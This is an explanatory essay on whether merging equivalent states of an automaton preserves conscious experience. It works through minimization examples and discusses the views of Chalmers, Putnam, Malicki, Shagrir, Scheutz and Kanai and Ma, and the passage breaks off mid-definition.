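# Does minimizing an automaton's redundant states preserve its conscious experience?

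## What minimizing an automaton does

An automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed set of internal states and rules that give the next state and the output for each state and input. A coin-operated turnstile works like a very small automaton. It is either locked or unlocked, a coin unlocks it, and a push through it locks it again. A steel mechanism, a computer program or a person holding a rope could all implement these rules, because they don't depend on what the turnstile is made of.

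Philosophers of mind took an interest in automata partly for that reason. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's role in a system makes it the state it is, whatever the system is made of. On this view, pain is a state that injury typically causes and that leads to wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. A creature with silicon in place of neurons could be in pain if some state of the silicon had those causes and effects.

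Experience is what it is like to be in a state, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. In the case of pain, it is the ache, as distinct from the wincing. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, separates psychological properties such as learning and perception, which he characterizes by their causal role, from phenomenal properties, which he characterizes by how they feel. We can ask what an experience is like (its character) and how much of it there is (its amount). Whether causal roles determine either is in dispute.

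An automaton often has more states than its behaviour requires. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Minimization merges equivalent states, and the smaller machine responds to every input exactly as the larger one did. Even if a system organized like the larger machine were conscious, one organized like the smaller machine might not have the same experience, or any at all.

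### Five states into three

A small machine illustrates the merger. Its inputs are 0 and 1, its outputs are the words "even" and "odd", and its output depends only on its current state. Four of its states come from *Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), a paper on what functionalists should mean by functional organization. The start state e is an addition to their example.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
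|---|---|---|---|
| e (start) | e | a | even |
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

On the inputs 1, 0, 1, the machine goes from e to a, b and then d, and the output changes from even to odd at the last step. In general, the output gives the parity of the number of 1s received after the first 1.

Minimization first removes unreachable states, which no sequence of inputs leads to from the start state. This machine has none, because a 1 leads from e to a, and b, c and d can all be reached from a. The next step is to find behaviourally equivalent states, which give the same outputs as each other for every sequence of future inputs. There are infinitely many sequences, so the procedure can't check them one by one. Instead, it starts by grouping states together and separates them only when it finds a difference in their behaviour.

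States with different outputs cannot be equivalent, so the first step is to group the states by output, which gives an even group {a, b, e} and an odd group {c, d}. The next step is to check where the members of each group lead. On input 0, a, b and e all stay in the even group. On input 1, a leads to c and b leads to d, both in the odd group, while e leads to a, in the even group. Input 1 therefore distinguishes e from a and b, so e goes into its own group. The odd group stays together, because c and d lead to each other on 0 and to a and b on 1.

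The groups are now {e}, {a, b} and {c, d}. Repeating the check splits none of them, because a and b lead to each other on 0 and into {c, d} on 1, and c and d lead to each other on 0 and into {a, b} on 1. Each group becomes a single state.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| {e} (start) | {e} | {a, b} | even |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | {c, d} | even |
| {c, d} | {c, d} | {a, b} | odd |

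The procedure can stop after the first round that splits no group, even though equivalence is defined over every possible future. After n rounds, the states still in the same group agree on every sequence of n inputs. If a round splits nothing, every later round starts from the same groups and cannot split anything either. Each round that does split something adds at least one group, and five states can form at most five groups, so the procedure always ends.

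*Minimization of automata* (2010) sorts most minimization algorithms into two families, those that refine a coarse grouping of states and those that merge states step by step. Hopcroft's algorithm belongs to the refining family. In the worst case, its running time grows in proportion to *n* log *n* for a machine with *n* states, which was the best known bound for the general case when the survey appeared.

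### Equivalence one step at a time

Computer scientists also use bisimulations to show that two states are equivalent, and this vocabulary will matter later because many authors use it. A bisimulation is a set of pairs of states in which both states in a pair have the same output, and any given input takes them to two states that also form a pair in the set. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains them as a pair.

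We can build such a set for a and b by following the table. The pair (a, b) leads to (b, a) on input 0 and to (c, d) on input 1. The pair (c, d) leads to (d, c) on 0 and back to (a, b) on 1. The two reversed pairs lead only to pairs already in the set, so the set is complete with four pairs. The states in each pair have the same output, so a and b are bisimilar. The same method fails at the first step for a and e, because input 1 takes them to c and a, which have different outputs.

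This test checks only one step ahead, but in a deterministic machine, one with exactly one next state for each state and input, it identifies the same pairs of states as behavioural equivalence, which concerns whole futures. The textbook *Kleene Algebra* (2025) proves this. If two states are bisimilar, their present outputs agree and their successors after any input are also bisimilar, so their outputs agree after every sequence of inputs. Conversely, the set of all pairs of states with the same future behaviour is a bisimulation. The two states in each pair have the same present output, since that is their response to no further input. Their successors after any given input also have the same future behaviour, because the original states agree on every sequence that begins with that input.

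That argument relies on determinism, which gives each state exactly one successor for each input. Without determinism, two machines can allow the same sequences without being bisimilar. For example, one drinks machine might take a coin and then offer both tea and coffee, while another takes a coin and then, by an internal choice the customer cannot influence, offers only tea or only coffee. Both allow coin then tea and coin then coffee, but after the coin only the first machine leaves both options open.

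The step-by-step notion came later than the minimization procedure. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, who points out that minimization was already known in the 1950s from work by Huffman and Moore, and that it strongly resembles a later partition-refinement algorithm by Paige and Tarjan.

### Why there is only one smallest machine

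For any behaviour that a deterministic finite automaton can produce, there is one smallest such automaton that produces it, unique apart from the names of its states. All correct minimization algorithms therefore give the same result.

The reason comes from looking at histories instead of states. Write *B*(*u*) for the output after the input history *u*. After *u*, the machine still has a whole pattern of responses ahead of it, which assigns to each further sequence *v* the output

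*B*ᵤ(*v*) = *B*(*uv*),

where *uv* is *u* followed by *v*. Kanai and Ma call *B*ᵤ the residual behaviour. It depends only on the behaviour *B* and not on the machine behind it. Now take any machine at all with behaviour *B*. If two histories bring it to the same state, everything after them must go the same way, so they have the same residual behaviour. The machine therefore needs at least one state for each residual behaviour. A machine with no unreachable states and no equivalent ones has exactly one for each, and then nothing remains to choose: the state for *B*ᵤ must have the output *B*(*u*), and input *i* must lead from it to the state for *B*ᵤᵢ.

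The example has three residual behaviours. State {e} has the one for histories with no 1s, {a, b} the one for histories with an odd number of 1s, and {c, d} the one for histories with a positive even number of 1s.

The result goes back to Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) and to the logicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode. Myhill's version puts two histories in the same class only if one can replace the other in the middle of any longer history without changing the outcome. Nerode's version, in *Linear automaton transformations* (1958), requires only that the two histories lead to the same outcome under every continuation, which gives fewer classes. Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) sets out both theorems, taking Myhill's from unpublished work, and credits Nerode with observing that the number of his classes is the least number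 of states that any automaton with the given behaviour can have.

The map from the large machine to the small one, which sends a and b to {a, b}, preserves both outputs and transitions. Going from a on input 1 and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then following the small machine's rule. Mathematicians call such a map a homomorphism, and Rutten, in *Automata and Coinduction*, rebuilds the classical theory on homomorphisms and bisimulations. The minimal machine is therefore itself an automaton, and if it starts in the state corresponding to the larger machine's, the two stay in corresponding states as they receive the same inputs.

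### Three ways of having more than the behaviour needs

People speak loosely of spare states, and at least three different things go under the name.

Some states are redundant because the machine can never reach them. If the five-state machine starts in a instead of e, then e is unreachable, because no other state leads to it. Minimization removes e, leaving Kanai and Ma's machine, which reduces to two states that track parity. Because e was not equivalent to any other state, removing it discards a way of responding that no other state has.

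The states a and b are redundant in a different way. The machine reaches both in ordinary operation, but the difference between them never affects its output. We can picture the four states a, b, c and d as the positions of two switches. One flips at every 1 and determines the output, while the other flips at every 0 and has no effect on the output or the first switch. The states a and b agree on the switch for 1s and differ on the switch for 0s. The larger machine therefore records whether the number of 0s since the first 1 is even or odd, but it cannot use this information. Merging a with b and c with d deletes the record. Kanai and Ma would call this an "implementation-level" distinction. Someone who thinks that experience can depend on internal records that never affect behaviour might say that this label understates the difference.

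Duplicated parts differ from redundant states because the spare thing is a component, and the states of the whole machine need not contain any repetition. Rabin and Scott define the direct product of two automata as a machine whose states are pairs, one state from each automaton, and which feeds every input to both. They use it to build a machine that accepts an input only when both components would, but the same construction also describes duplication. If two copies of the five-state machine run side by side from the start, with the output taken from either copy, there are twenty-five possible pairs of states. But both copies start in e and receive the same inputs, so they are always in the same state, and only the pairs (e, e), (a, a), (b, b), (c, c) and (d, d) ever occur. Minimization removes the other twenty as unreachable and merges the remaining five into three.

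Running two or fifty copies in lockstep adds no reachable states, so minimizing them gives the same machine as minimizing one. The twenty unreachable pairs of states are those in which the two copies disagree. These pairs matter only when a part fails, which is why engineers often guard against failure by running three copies and letting the majority decide.

### What the merger keeps

Minimization preserves an automaton's response to every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences that never occur. A tape recording of the five-state machine's outputs on one afternoon would fail on the first new input, but the minimal machine would respond just as the original would. Minimization does not preserve the number of states or the division into parts. Rabin and Scott, who treat an automaton as a black box that answers yes or no to questions, write that they are "not concerned with how the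 machine is built but with what it can do".

What an automaton does depends on its interface, the choice of what counts as input and output. The three-state result holds when the only output is the word "even" or "odd". If the switch for 0s also had a small light that counted as output, a and b would differ immediately, e would differ from both after one more input, and all five states would remain. If instead the display broke and showed the same blank in every state, all five states would merge into one. The same applies to the duplicated machine. If its inputs include faults that strike a single copy, and its outputs include a warning light for disagreement, then mismatched pairs become reachable and the light distinguishes them from matched ones.

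Kanai and Ma acknowledge that different choices of inputs, outputs, interventions and timescale may give different minimal machines, and they hold that a theory of consciousness has to say which choice is relevant. Once that choice is made, the grouping of states depends on what the system would do, not on an observer's preference. This seems right, but much of the difficulty lies in making that choice. For a person, the interface might include only speech and movement, or it might include everything a neuroscientist could do with an electrode. The second option would leave far fewer states to merge.

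### Machines made of something

Automata are abstract and brains are not, so the question about experience also needs an account of how a physical system can have the organization of an automaton. Chalmers calls this relation implementation. A physical system implements an automaton when one can map its physical states, inputs and outputs onto those of the automaton so that, whenever the system is in a state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this reliably causes it to enter the state and produce the output that the rule for S and I prescribes. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that almost any object implements almost any automaton, because one can label the object's successive physical states over ten minutes so that they match the automaton's successive states over the same time. Chalmers answers that these labels match only what happened to occur. Because the causation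 must be reliable, the rules must also hold for inputs and states that did not occur, and an arbitrary rock or wall would not satisfy them.

On this account, an object can implement many automata at once, and Chalmers accepts that there is no such thing as *the* computation it performs. A device that implements the five-state machine also implements the three-state one, because we can map its physical states for a and b to the single state {a, b}. A device with only three relevant states does not implement the five-state machine, because it has no separate states for a and b. Replacing the first device with the second therefore preserves the three-state computation but ends the five-state one. This removes the basis of the experience if the experience depends on the five-state computation, but not if it depends on the three-state one.

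Chalmers also thinks that plain automata are too coarse for describing minds, because each of their states is a single unstructured label. He proposes the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, whose state is a list of the states of separate parts. Each part has a rule that determines its new state from the input and the old states of all the parts. The five-state machine becomes a CSA with three parts: the switch for 1s, the switch for 0s, and a third switch that records whether the first 1 has arrived. To implement a CSA, a physical system must have a distinct component for each item on the list, most naturally a distinct physical region, and the components must influence one another as the rules prescribe. Every finite CSA has a plain automaton with the same inputs and outputs, so nothing new becomes computable, but a physical system must meet stricter conditions to implement the CSA.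 Chalmers gives the example of a CSA with a thousand parts and ten possible values for each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and the system would have to obey a rule for each one, which very few physical systems would do.

Ordinary minimization works on the states of the whole automaton, so it does not preserve the list. The merged state {a, b} does not specify any switch settings. An engineer building the three-state machine out of parts would have to choose the parts anew, and could do so in several ways.

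### What could happen to the experience

Chalmers argues that most mental properties, including experience, survive any change that keeps the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts, such as replacing a neuron with a chip that does the same job. His main reason is that the subject could never notice a change in experience after such a swap, since everything involved in noticing stays the same. Merging an automaton's redundant states would preserve the subject's reports but change the internal pattern, so his argument does not apply as it stands. One can therefore accept Chalmers's principle and still be unsure whether the merger preserves experience.

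Minimizing an automaton might leave its experience unchanged. Kanai and Ma think a functionalist should accept this, because they propose that if functionalism is true, only the minimal machine matters to consciousness. They do not claim to have shown that functionalism is true. Alternatively, minimizing might reduce the amount of experience without changing its character. This view is most appealing when the merger removes a duplicate, because someone who believes that two copies of a mind running in step have twice as much experience as one will expect removing a copy to halve the experience.

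Minimizing might also change the experience, or remove it entirely. Chalmers remarks that two mentally distinct systems can have the same behavioural dispositions. The silent count of 0s illustrates how this could happen, if a record that never affects any output could still affect what it is like to be the system. As for removing experience, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a giant lookup table that stores a suitable reply to everything anyone could say to it, and Chalmers allows that such a table might match a person's behaviour and have no mind.

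## A machine that tests for primes and always answers zero

Two automata can behave identically but have almost nothing in common internally. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes two machines that take numbers as input and always output zero. One does nothing else. The other exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the result. Chalmers uses the example in discussing whether functionalism really differs from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

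### From eighteen states to one

Chalmers doesn't write out the prime tester's states, but we can build a small version. It accepts the numbers from 2 to 10 and a signal to wait, and it starts in a ready state. When a number arrives, the machine divides it by each smaller number in turn, starting with 2, one division per step, until a division leaves no remainder or no smaller numbers are left. Inputs during the calculation have no effect on it. When the calculation ends, the machine enters a "prime" or "not prime" state and stays there until it receives another number.

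Given 9, for example, it divides by 2, divides by 3, and enters the state for "not prime". Given 2, it has no divisors to try and goes straight to the state for "prime". The machine has eighteen states, all of which output zero: a ready state, one state for each of the fifteen divisions it can carry out, and one for each of the two verdicts.

All eighteen states of this machine output zero, so minimization starts with them in one group. Every transition stays within that group, so it never splits. The result is a single state that outputs zero and returns to itself on every input. The machine that never calculated anything has the same minimal form.

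Minimization removes the calculation because no output depends on it. If the verdict states displayed "prime" and "not prime" instead of zero, minimization would leave ten states. It would still merge some divisions, such as 4 by 2 and 6 by 2, because both lead to "not prime" at the next step. The ten states would encode which verdict was coming and how many steps away it was, but not the number being tested.

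### Putnam's claim that functionalism implies behaviourism

Putnam argued that almost any object implements almost any automaton without inputs or outputs. He saw that the argument had to change for automata with inputs and outputs, since a physical system must at least be able to take in the right inputs and give the right outputs. For these he claimed only that any physical system with the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. On this claim, a device that always outputs zero implements the prime tester. Putnam concluded, in a passage Chalmers quotes, that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

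This would remove the main advantage that functionalists claim over behaviourists. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalism requires mental states to have certain causal relations to other internal states. Behaviourism has no such requirement, so it ascribes minds to some possible systems that functionalism excludes. If having the right behaviour were enough to implement the right automaton, the requirement about internal states would exclude nothing.

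Chalmers objects, as he did to the original argument, that Putnam's labels fit only what actually happened, but he finds that a small addition repairs the argument. Suppose the device that always outputs zero also keeps a list of every input it has received. We can count the list "9, wait" as the state of dividing 9 by 3, because the prime tester would be in that state after those inputs, and label every other possible list in the same way. Whatever input comes next, the list grows by one entry, and the longer list already has the correct label. The device therefore meets the conditions for implementing the prime tester, although it never divides anything.

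The general version also needs what Chalmers calls a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is in. Its other positions stand for states that the automaton can't reach from its initial state. He says that with this addition, functionalism about simple automata almost reduces to behaviourism, since any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike if each carried a dial and a running video camera.

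An obvious objection is that the list is irrelevant, since the device would output zero without it. Chalmers considers ruling out such cases by requiring causal relevance, and he leaves that option open, but he worries that the requirement might exclude too much. The prime tester's calculation doesn't affect its output either, so a rule that excluded the list for that reason would also exclude the division.

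### The argument from minimization

In a parenthesis, Chalmers adds another argument for the same conclusion. Putnam does not mention this argument, and it needs no dials or cameras. It relies on a principle Chalmers labels (++). Suppose a cognitive system implements two automata, F and G, each sufficient to produce the system's behaviour, and G implements F. According to (++), the system's cognitive properties arise from F, and the additional structure in G is an irrelevant implementation detail.

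Computer programs show why someone might accept this. A processor runs a chess program by executing lower-level instructions that move numbers between memory locations. Two computers might use different locations, and we would still say they play chess the same way. We attribute the chess to the program that the instructions implement.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any two cognitive systems with the same behaviour, each of which has its cognitive properties because it implements some automaton.
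2. Minimizing either automaton gives the same minimal machine, so both systems implement that machine.
3. The minimal machine is sufficient for the behaviour, and both larger automata implement it. By (++), each system's cognitive properties arise from the minimal machine.
4. The two systems therefore have the same cognitive properties.

Every physical system implements a trivial automaton with one state, so without the clause about behaviour in (++), the principle would trace everyone's mind to that automaton. The clause prevents this because a one-state automaton cannot produce a person's behaviour. The argument also depends on the minimal machine being unique, since otherwise two systems with the same behaviour might have no smallest machine in common.

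Chalmers concludes that if functionalism is not to reduce to behaviourism, we must reject either (++) or simple automata as the basis of cognition.

The principle (++) is much more contentious than the chess example suggests. We credit the program with the chess because playing chess is a matter of which moves the computer makes in which positions. But functionalists and behaviourists disagree about whether having a mind is also a matter of outputs. A functionalist could accept everything we say about chess programs and still hold that structure can matter to a mind even when it is unnecessary for behaviour.

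A real person who silently tested numbers for primes and always said "zero" would probably have thoughts that a person who just said "zero" would lack. But the two would not be behaviourally equivalent. If we later asked them whether 9 was prime, the one who had done the division might answer sooner. To match Chalmers's example, the calculation could not affect anything the person could ever say or do, including how quickly they did it. Our intuitions about ordinary silent thought are a poor guide to such a case.

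### Turing machines and the tape

Putnam's early version of functionalism identified mental states with the internal states of a Turing machine rather than a finite automaton. A Turing machine has a central unit with finitely many states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step, a head reads the symbol on one square, writes a symbol there and moves one square left or right, and the central unit goes into its next state.

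In *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, Maciej Malicki (2021) defines a Turing machine's behaviour as the full contents of the tape and the position of the head at every step. Two internal states are behaviourally equivalent if, from every starting tape and head position, they lead to the same sequence of tapes and head positions. Malicki proves that every Turing machine is behaviourally equivalent to one in which no two internal states are equivalent.

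Malicki's proof removes duplicate states by redirecting transitions. Suppose q and q′ are equivalent. If no transition leads into q, he deletes it. Otherwise he redirects a transition into q so that it leads to q′, which leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged, then looks for another pair. To ensure the procedure ends, he ranks the states with the initial state at the top and always redirects from the lower-ranked state of a pair to the higher. Each redirection moves one transition up the ranking, and there are finitely many transitions and ranks, so eventually no equivalent pairs remain.

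Malicki thinks this is a problem for anyone who identifies mental states with the internal states of a Turing machine. If the machine T correctly describes some creature's mind, then by the theorem there is another machine, T′, that accounts for the same behaviour and whose states one can tell apart by behaviour alone. Malicki grants that T might be the correct model and T′ the wrong one, but he argues that under machine functionalism we cannot know this without an independent theory of mind. He infers that, within machine functionalism alone, mental states can be reduced to behavioural ones.

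The theorem shows that a machine without duplicate states exists, not that the creature's own states are free of duplicates. Someone who thinks that T is the right model can agree that T′ would behave identically but deny that it would have the same mind. To get from the existence of T′ to a claim about the creature, we need something like (++), or the view that there are no facts about minds beyond those that can be distinguished in the theory. Chalmers at least states his principle openly. Malicki's theorem also guarantees only that each machine has some reduced version, not that two machines with the same behaviour share one, which step 2 of Chalmers's argument requires.

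Malicki also defines behaviour much more broadly than Chalmers does. Suppose a Turing machine tests whether 9 is prime by writing the remainders on its tape, erasing them and writing zero. For Malicki, every symbol it writes along the way is part of its behaviour. A machine that wrote zero immediately would not be equivalent to it, so the reduction would preserve the calculation. The reduction removes only differences within the central unit that never affect the tape or the head. The eighteen-state prime tester, by contrast, does the whole calculation in its internal states, and minimization removes all of it.

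This limits what the theorem can show about the second view Malicki discusses, the representational theory of mind associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this theory, Jones expects to meet Cecil at the railway station if Jones's mind stands in the relation of expecting to a mental representation with that content. In the Turing machine version, the central unit is in a state for expecting and the head points to the part of the tape that encodes "meet Cecil at the railway station". Malicki argues that we may be able to identify even the state for expecting by its dispositions. But the tape is now part of the mind, so these are dispositions to change the mind's own representations, and he says they should be called "representational dispositions". Identifying a state by its effects on other parts of the mind is roughly what functionalists wanted to do, and it is very different from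 behaviourism.

According to Malicki, fifty years of effort have not produced a convincing formal account of a Turing machine's internal structure that would tell us which machine is the right model. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) are an attempt to supply this kind of structure.

### Machines with parts

Chalmers takes the prime tester as a reason to prefer CSAs to simple automata. As a CSA, the prime tester could have three parts, each in its own physical region: one for the number being tested, one for the current divisor, and one that records whether the machine is ready, dividing or finished and, if finished, its verdict.

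A physical system that implements this CSA must respond correctly to every combination of values, even those that never come up in normal operation. The eighteen-state machine never divides 9 by 5, because it stops when it finds that 3 divides 9. But if we set the number to 9 and the divisor to 5 by hand, an implementation of the CSA must then divide 9 by 6. This is what Chalmers means by saying that the parts are independently variable. The device with the list of inputs does not implement the CSA, because it has no separate regions for the number and the divisor.

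Chalmers asks whether a cleverer list could pass. If each of three parts kept its own list of inputs, the parts wouldn't influence one another as the rules require. Every part could instead record the previous contents of all three parts plus the new input. We could then label each part's contents correctly, because they determine everything that came before. But the contents of each part would become about three times as long at every step, and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. A CSA complex enough for a mind would have many more than three parts, so such a system would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of a brain's activity.

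No such system could exist in practice, but Chalmers is still troubled that it would count as an implementation if it did. He suggests two repairs, requiring a uniform causal mechanism for each transition and requiring causal relevance, but works out neither. He also thinks that requiring distinct regions may be too strict, because computers with virtual memory store the same component in different places at different times. But some independence requirement is necessary. If the parts could be arbitrary overlapping groupings of a system's states, anything that implemented a simple automaton would also implement every CSA that corresponds to it, so dividing the system into parts would add no constraint.

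### Does the division into parts block the argument?

CSAs solve the problem of the device with the list, but it is less clear that they solve the problem of minimization. Chalmers does not ask whether the minimization argument also applies to CSAs, so the reasoning in the next few paragraphs is not his, although it starts from his claim that one can straightforwardly describe any simple automaton as a CSA.

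The most direct way to do this is to use a list with one item, which makes the minimal machine a CSA with one part. A system that has the minimal machine's behaviour because it implements some larger automaton also implements this one-part CSA, with the whole system as the single region. The single part meets the independence requirement automatically, because there are no other parts.

Suppose that (++) applies to CSAs as well as to simple automata. A brain implements a CSA with billions of parts, and it also implements the one-part CSA, which is sufficient for its behaviour. By (++), its cognitive properties arise from the one-part CSA. So moving to CSAs still leaves us with the conclusion that behaviourally equivalent systems have the same minds.

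Chalmers could reply that (++) is a principle about simple automata, so someone who has rejected those as the basis of cognition no longer needs it. (++) is indeed worded that way. But the reason for accepting it was that structure beyond what the behaviour requires is irrelevant detail, and that reason isn't specific to simple automata. If it's a good reason, it also applies to the division into parts, which the behaviour doesn't require either. So someone who holds that the parts matter to the mind must reject that reason, and must give up (++), at least in its general form, as well as simple automata.

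We might be able to keep a restricted version of the principle, under which we would credit a mind to the smaller automaton only when it preserves the larger one's division into parts. This would stop us from collapsing a brain into a single part. But any useful description of a brain collapses something. When we treat neurons as the parts, we ignore the arrangement of molecules inside each neuron, and most functionalists want to allow this. We would need a reason to permit merging molecules into neurons but forbid merging neurons into one whole brain.

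Functionalists have not agreed on which functional organization matters for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which develops a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, breaks computational functionalism into several claims that one can dispute independently. One is that a simulation of the brain would preserve "whatever functional organisation mental states depend on". One can accept that the brain's dynamics are computable, and even that a computer could simulate them in practice, without knowing which organization that is.

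### Which machine would fix the experience?

Without (++), there is no agreed rule for which automaton determines the experience of a system that implements both a large automaton and its minimal version. If a system with redundant states is conscious because of an automaton it implements, its experience might depend on the minimal automaton, on the larger one, or on both, in which case the system would have more than one mind.

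If experience depends on the minimal machine, merging redundant states doesn't change the experience. (++) gives this result, and Kanai and Ma reach a similar view by another route. As *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) acknowledges, this view identifies states only by their complete future roles with respect to the interface. The minimal machine has the advantage of being unique once we fix the interface, so we don't need to decide how much detail to include.

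The larger machine has no comparable advantage, because there is usually a still larger one. A computer implements an automaton whose states are patterns of 0s and 1s, another whose states are exact voltages, and so on down to the physics of its electrons. The philosopher Oron Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* discusses a way to end this series, using an idea from Matthias Scheutz. We first choose a physical theory, such as circuit theory, that determines which physical states to distinguish. The system's characteristic automaton then captures its entire causal structure at that level.

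Shagrir calls it ad hoc to stipulate that minds go with characteristic automata. On this view, he says, a person would no longer have a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. A defender could answer that the discovery would change only our opinion of which automaton her mind had depended on all along. Shagrir's other objection seems stronger. Computer scientists can choose a level of description based on what a device is for and what is convenient to build. But it would be circular for a functionalist who wants to explain minds to choose the level that gives humans minds and rocks none.

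The remaining possibility is that both machines matter. Chalmers accepts that "a given physical hunk of matter can be associated with more than one mind", and proposes that mental properties belong to a pair: a system and a CSA it implements. His example is a future computer that runs two complex AI programs at once.

Shagrir describes a stranger way for a single object to implement two automata. He imagines an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can have a low voltage (under 2.5 volts), a medium one (2.5 to 5) or a high one (5 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate's logical function depends on which voltages we count as 1.

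| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

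If only high voltages count as 1, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. If medium voltages also count as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so this is an OR gate. Both descriptions satisfy Chalmers's conditions. Shagrir argues that we could use gates like this one to build a large system that implements two equally complex automata at the same time. If implementing the right automaton is sufficient for having a mind, such a system could have two minds.

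He adds a variant in which both descriptions give an AND gate. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. When both inputs are at 3 volts, the output is too. One description counts this as two 0s giving 0, and the other counts it as two 1s giving 1. A system made of such gates could implement the same automaton twice at once, with each implementation in a different state. One mind might then see a ball as wholly red while the other sees it as wholly blue. Shagrir admits he has no proof that this is possible, partly because nobody knows which automata are sufficient for a mind.

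Looking at what the gates are connected to doesn't always exclude one of the descriptions. If medium and high voltages both move an arm and low voltages do not, it seems natural to count both as 1. But Shagrir points out that in another system the arm could move a little at medium voltages and a lot at high ones, and then we can again count the small movement as 0 or 1. Specifying the outputs physically would avoid this, but then a robot with metal arms could never have the same mind as a human.

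Chalmers does not find the prospect of two minds very troubling. Shagrir thinks it counts against the claim that computation is sufficient for a mind, and his companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), argues that it also undermines the idea that the mental depends on the physical. One of his worries is that the extra mind would be deluded and its states would have no effect on what the body does.

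But a machine with redundant states isn't quite like Chalmers's example or Shagrir's. Chalmers's two AI programs on one computer can change independently of each other. Shagrir's AND and OR descriptions assign different values to the same voltages, and neither implements the other, so (++) would give no basis for choosing between them. In minimization, the larger machine's state always determines the smaller one's, and both give the same outputs under the same interface. The smaller machine is just a less detailed description of the larger one, which makes it harder to regard them as two subjects.

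The eighteen-state prime tester also implements more than two machines. If we merge the states that would be equivalent if it displayed its verdicts, but still let every state output zero, we get a ten-state machine with the same behaviour. The system therefore implements the eighteen-state, ten-state and one-state machines, among others, and a brain would implement vastly more. Someone who attributes a separate mind to each of these machines should expect merging redundant states to end the larger machines' minds and leave the minimal machine's mind unchanged. No report could reveal the loss, because all of these minds would share the same outputs.

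## The proposal that only the minimal machine matters

Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, defends a definition of implementation on which running a machine always counts as running its minimal version, and vice versa. If this definition is right, we don't have to choose between the two.

### Implementation by bisimulation

Many accounts of implementation rely on an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between physical and computational states that also matches their transitions. On such an account, a device that implements the five-state machine needs five kinds of physical state, one each for e, a, b, c and d. Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, had already argued that matching states with states cannot answer Putnam's argument about implementation. The later paper replaces isomorphism with bisimulation. Scheutz wants a definition that blocks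 unwanted implementations like Putnam's and fits how people who work with computers think about computation.

Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, often delete a variable that a program updates but never uses. Programmers regard the result as the same program running more efficiently. It has fewer distinct states, so no isomorphism can match the two versions, but a bisimulation can.

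The five-state and three-state machines are also bisimilar. We can pair e with {e}, both a and b with {a, b}, and both c and d with {c, d}. Paired states have the same output, and any input takes them to states that are also paired. The machines aren't isomorphic, because five states can't be matched one-to-one with three. On Chalmers's account, a device needs all five states to implement both machines. If bisimulation is enough for implementation, a three-state device implements both too.

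Scheutz says that his definition "drives a wedge" between causal and computational complexity. The five-state device has more going on inside it, because a switch flips at every 0, but it doesn't perform a different computation. He thinks that computationalism, the view that cognition is computation, seems unaffected, but that the consequences for functionalism are unclear and need further investigation.

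Functionalism is the harder case because functionalists define mental states partly by their relations to other internal states, and the two devices differ in their internal states. If the switch for 0s is part of the organization that functionalists care about, two devices could run the same computation, in Scheutz's sense, and still differ mentally. If it isn't, the three-state device has everything that matters. Kanai and Ma propose that functionalists should leave the switch out of that organization.

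### Canonical functionalism

Kanai and Ma developed their view, canonical functionalism, to avoid making a system's experience depend on anyone's choice of labels. An observer can call a voltage "1" or a pattern of activity in a network "red", but could have chosen other labels. Kanai and Ma therefore look for a kind of functional organization that requires no labels.

Kanai and Ma use the example of an elevator controller. In one of its states, the doors are open at floor 3 and a request from floor 7 is waiting. From this state, the close button may shut the doors, the alarm button may start emergency mode, and the next trip may be upward. The controller might store the request in either of two memory registers. If no possible interaction would reveal which register it used, they count the two cases as one functional state.

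The formal version describes a system *S* by its set of states, its starting state, its transition rule and its output rule. The table explains the symbols using the four-state machine, which is the five-state machine without state e. I and O stand for the sets of possible inputs and outputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the four-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | the set of internal states | a, b, c, d |
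| *x*₀ | the starting state | a, for example |
| *δ*(*x*, *i*) | the next state from *x* on input *i* | *δ*(a, 1) = c |
| *δ\**(*x*, *w*) | the state reached from *x* after the whole input sequence *w* | *δ\**(a, 101) = b |
| *o*(*x*) | the output in state *x* | *o*(b) = even |
| *b*(*x*, *w*) | the output after starting in *x* and receiving *w* | *b*(a, 101) = even |
| *R* | the states that some input sequence reaches from *x*₀ | all four |
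| [*x*] | the group of states equivalent to *x* | [a] = {a, b} |

The complete future behaviour of a state *x* is the whole function that assigns an output *b*(*x*, *w*) to every finite input sequence *w*, including the empty one. It is defined by

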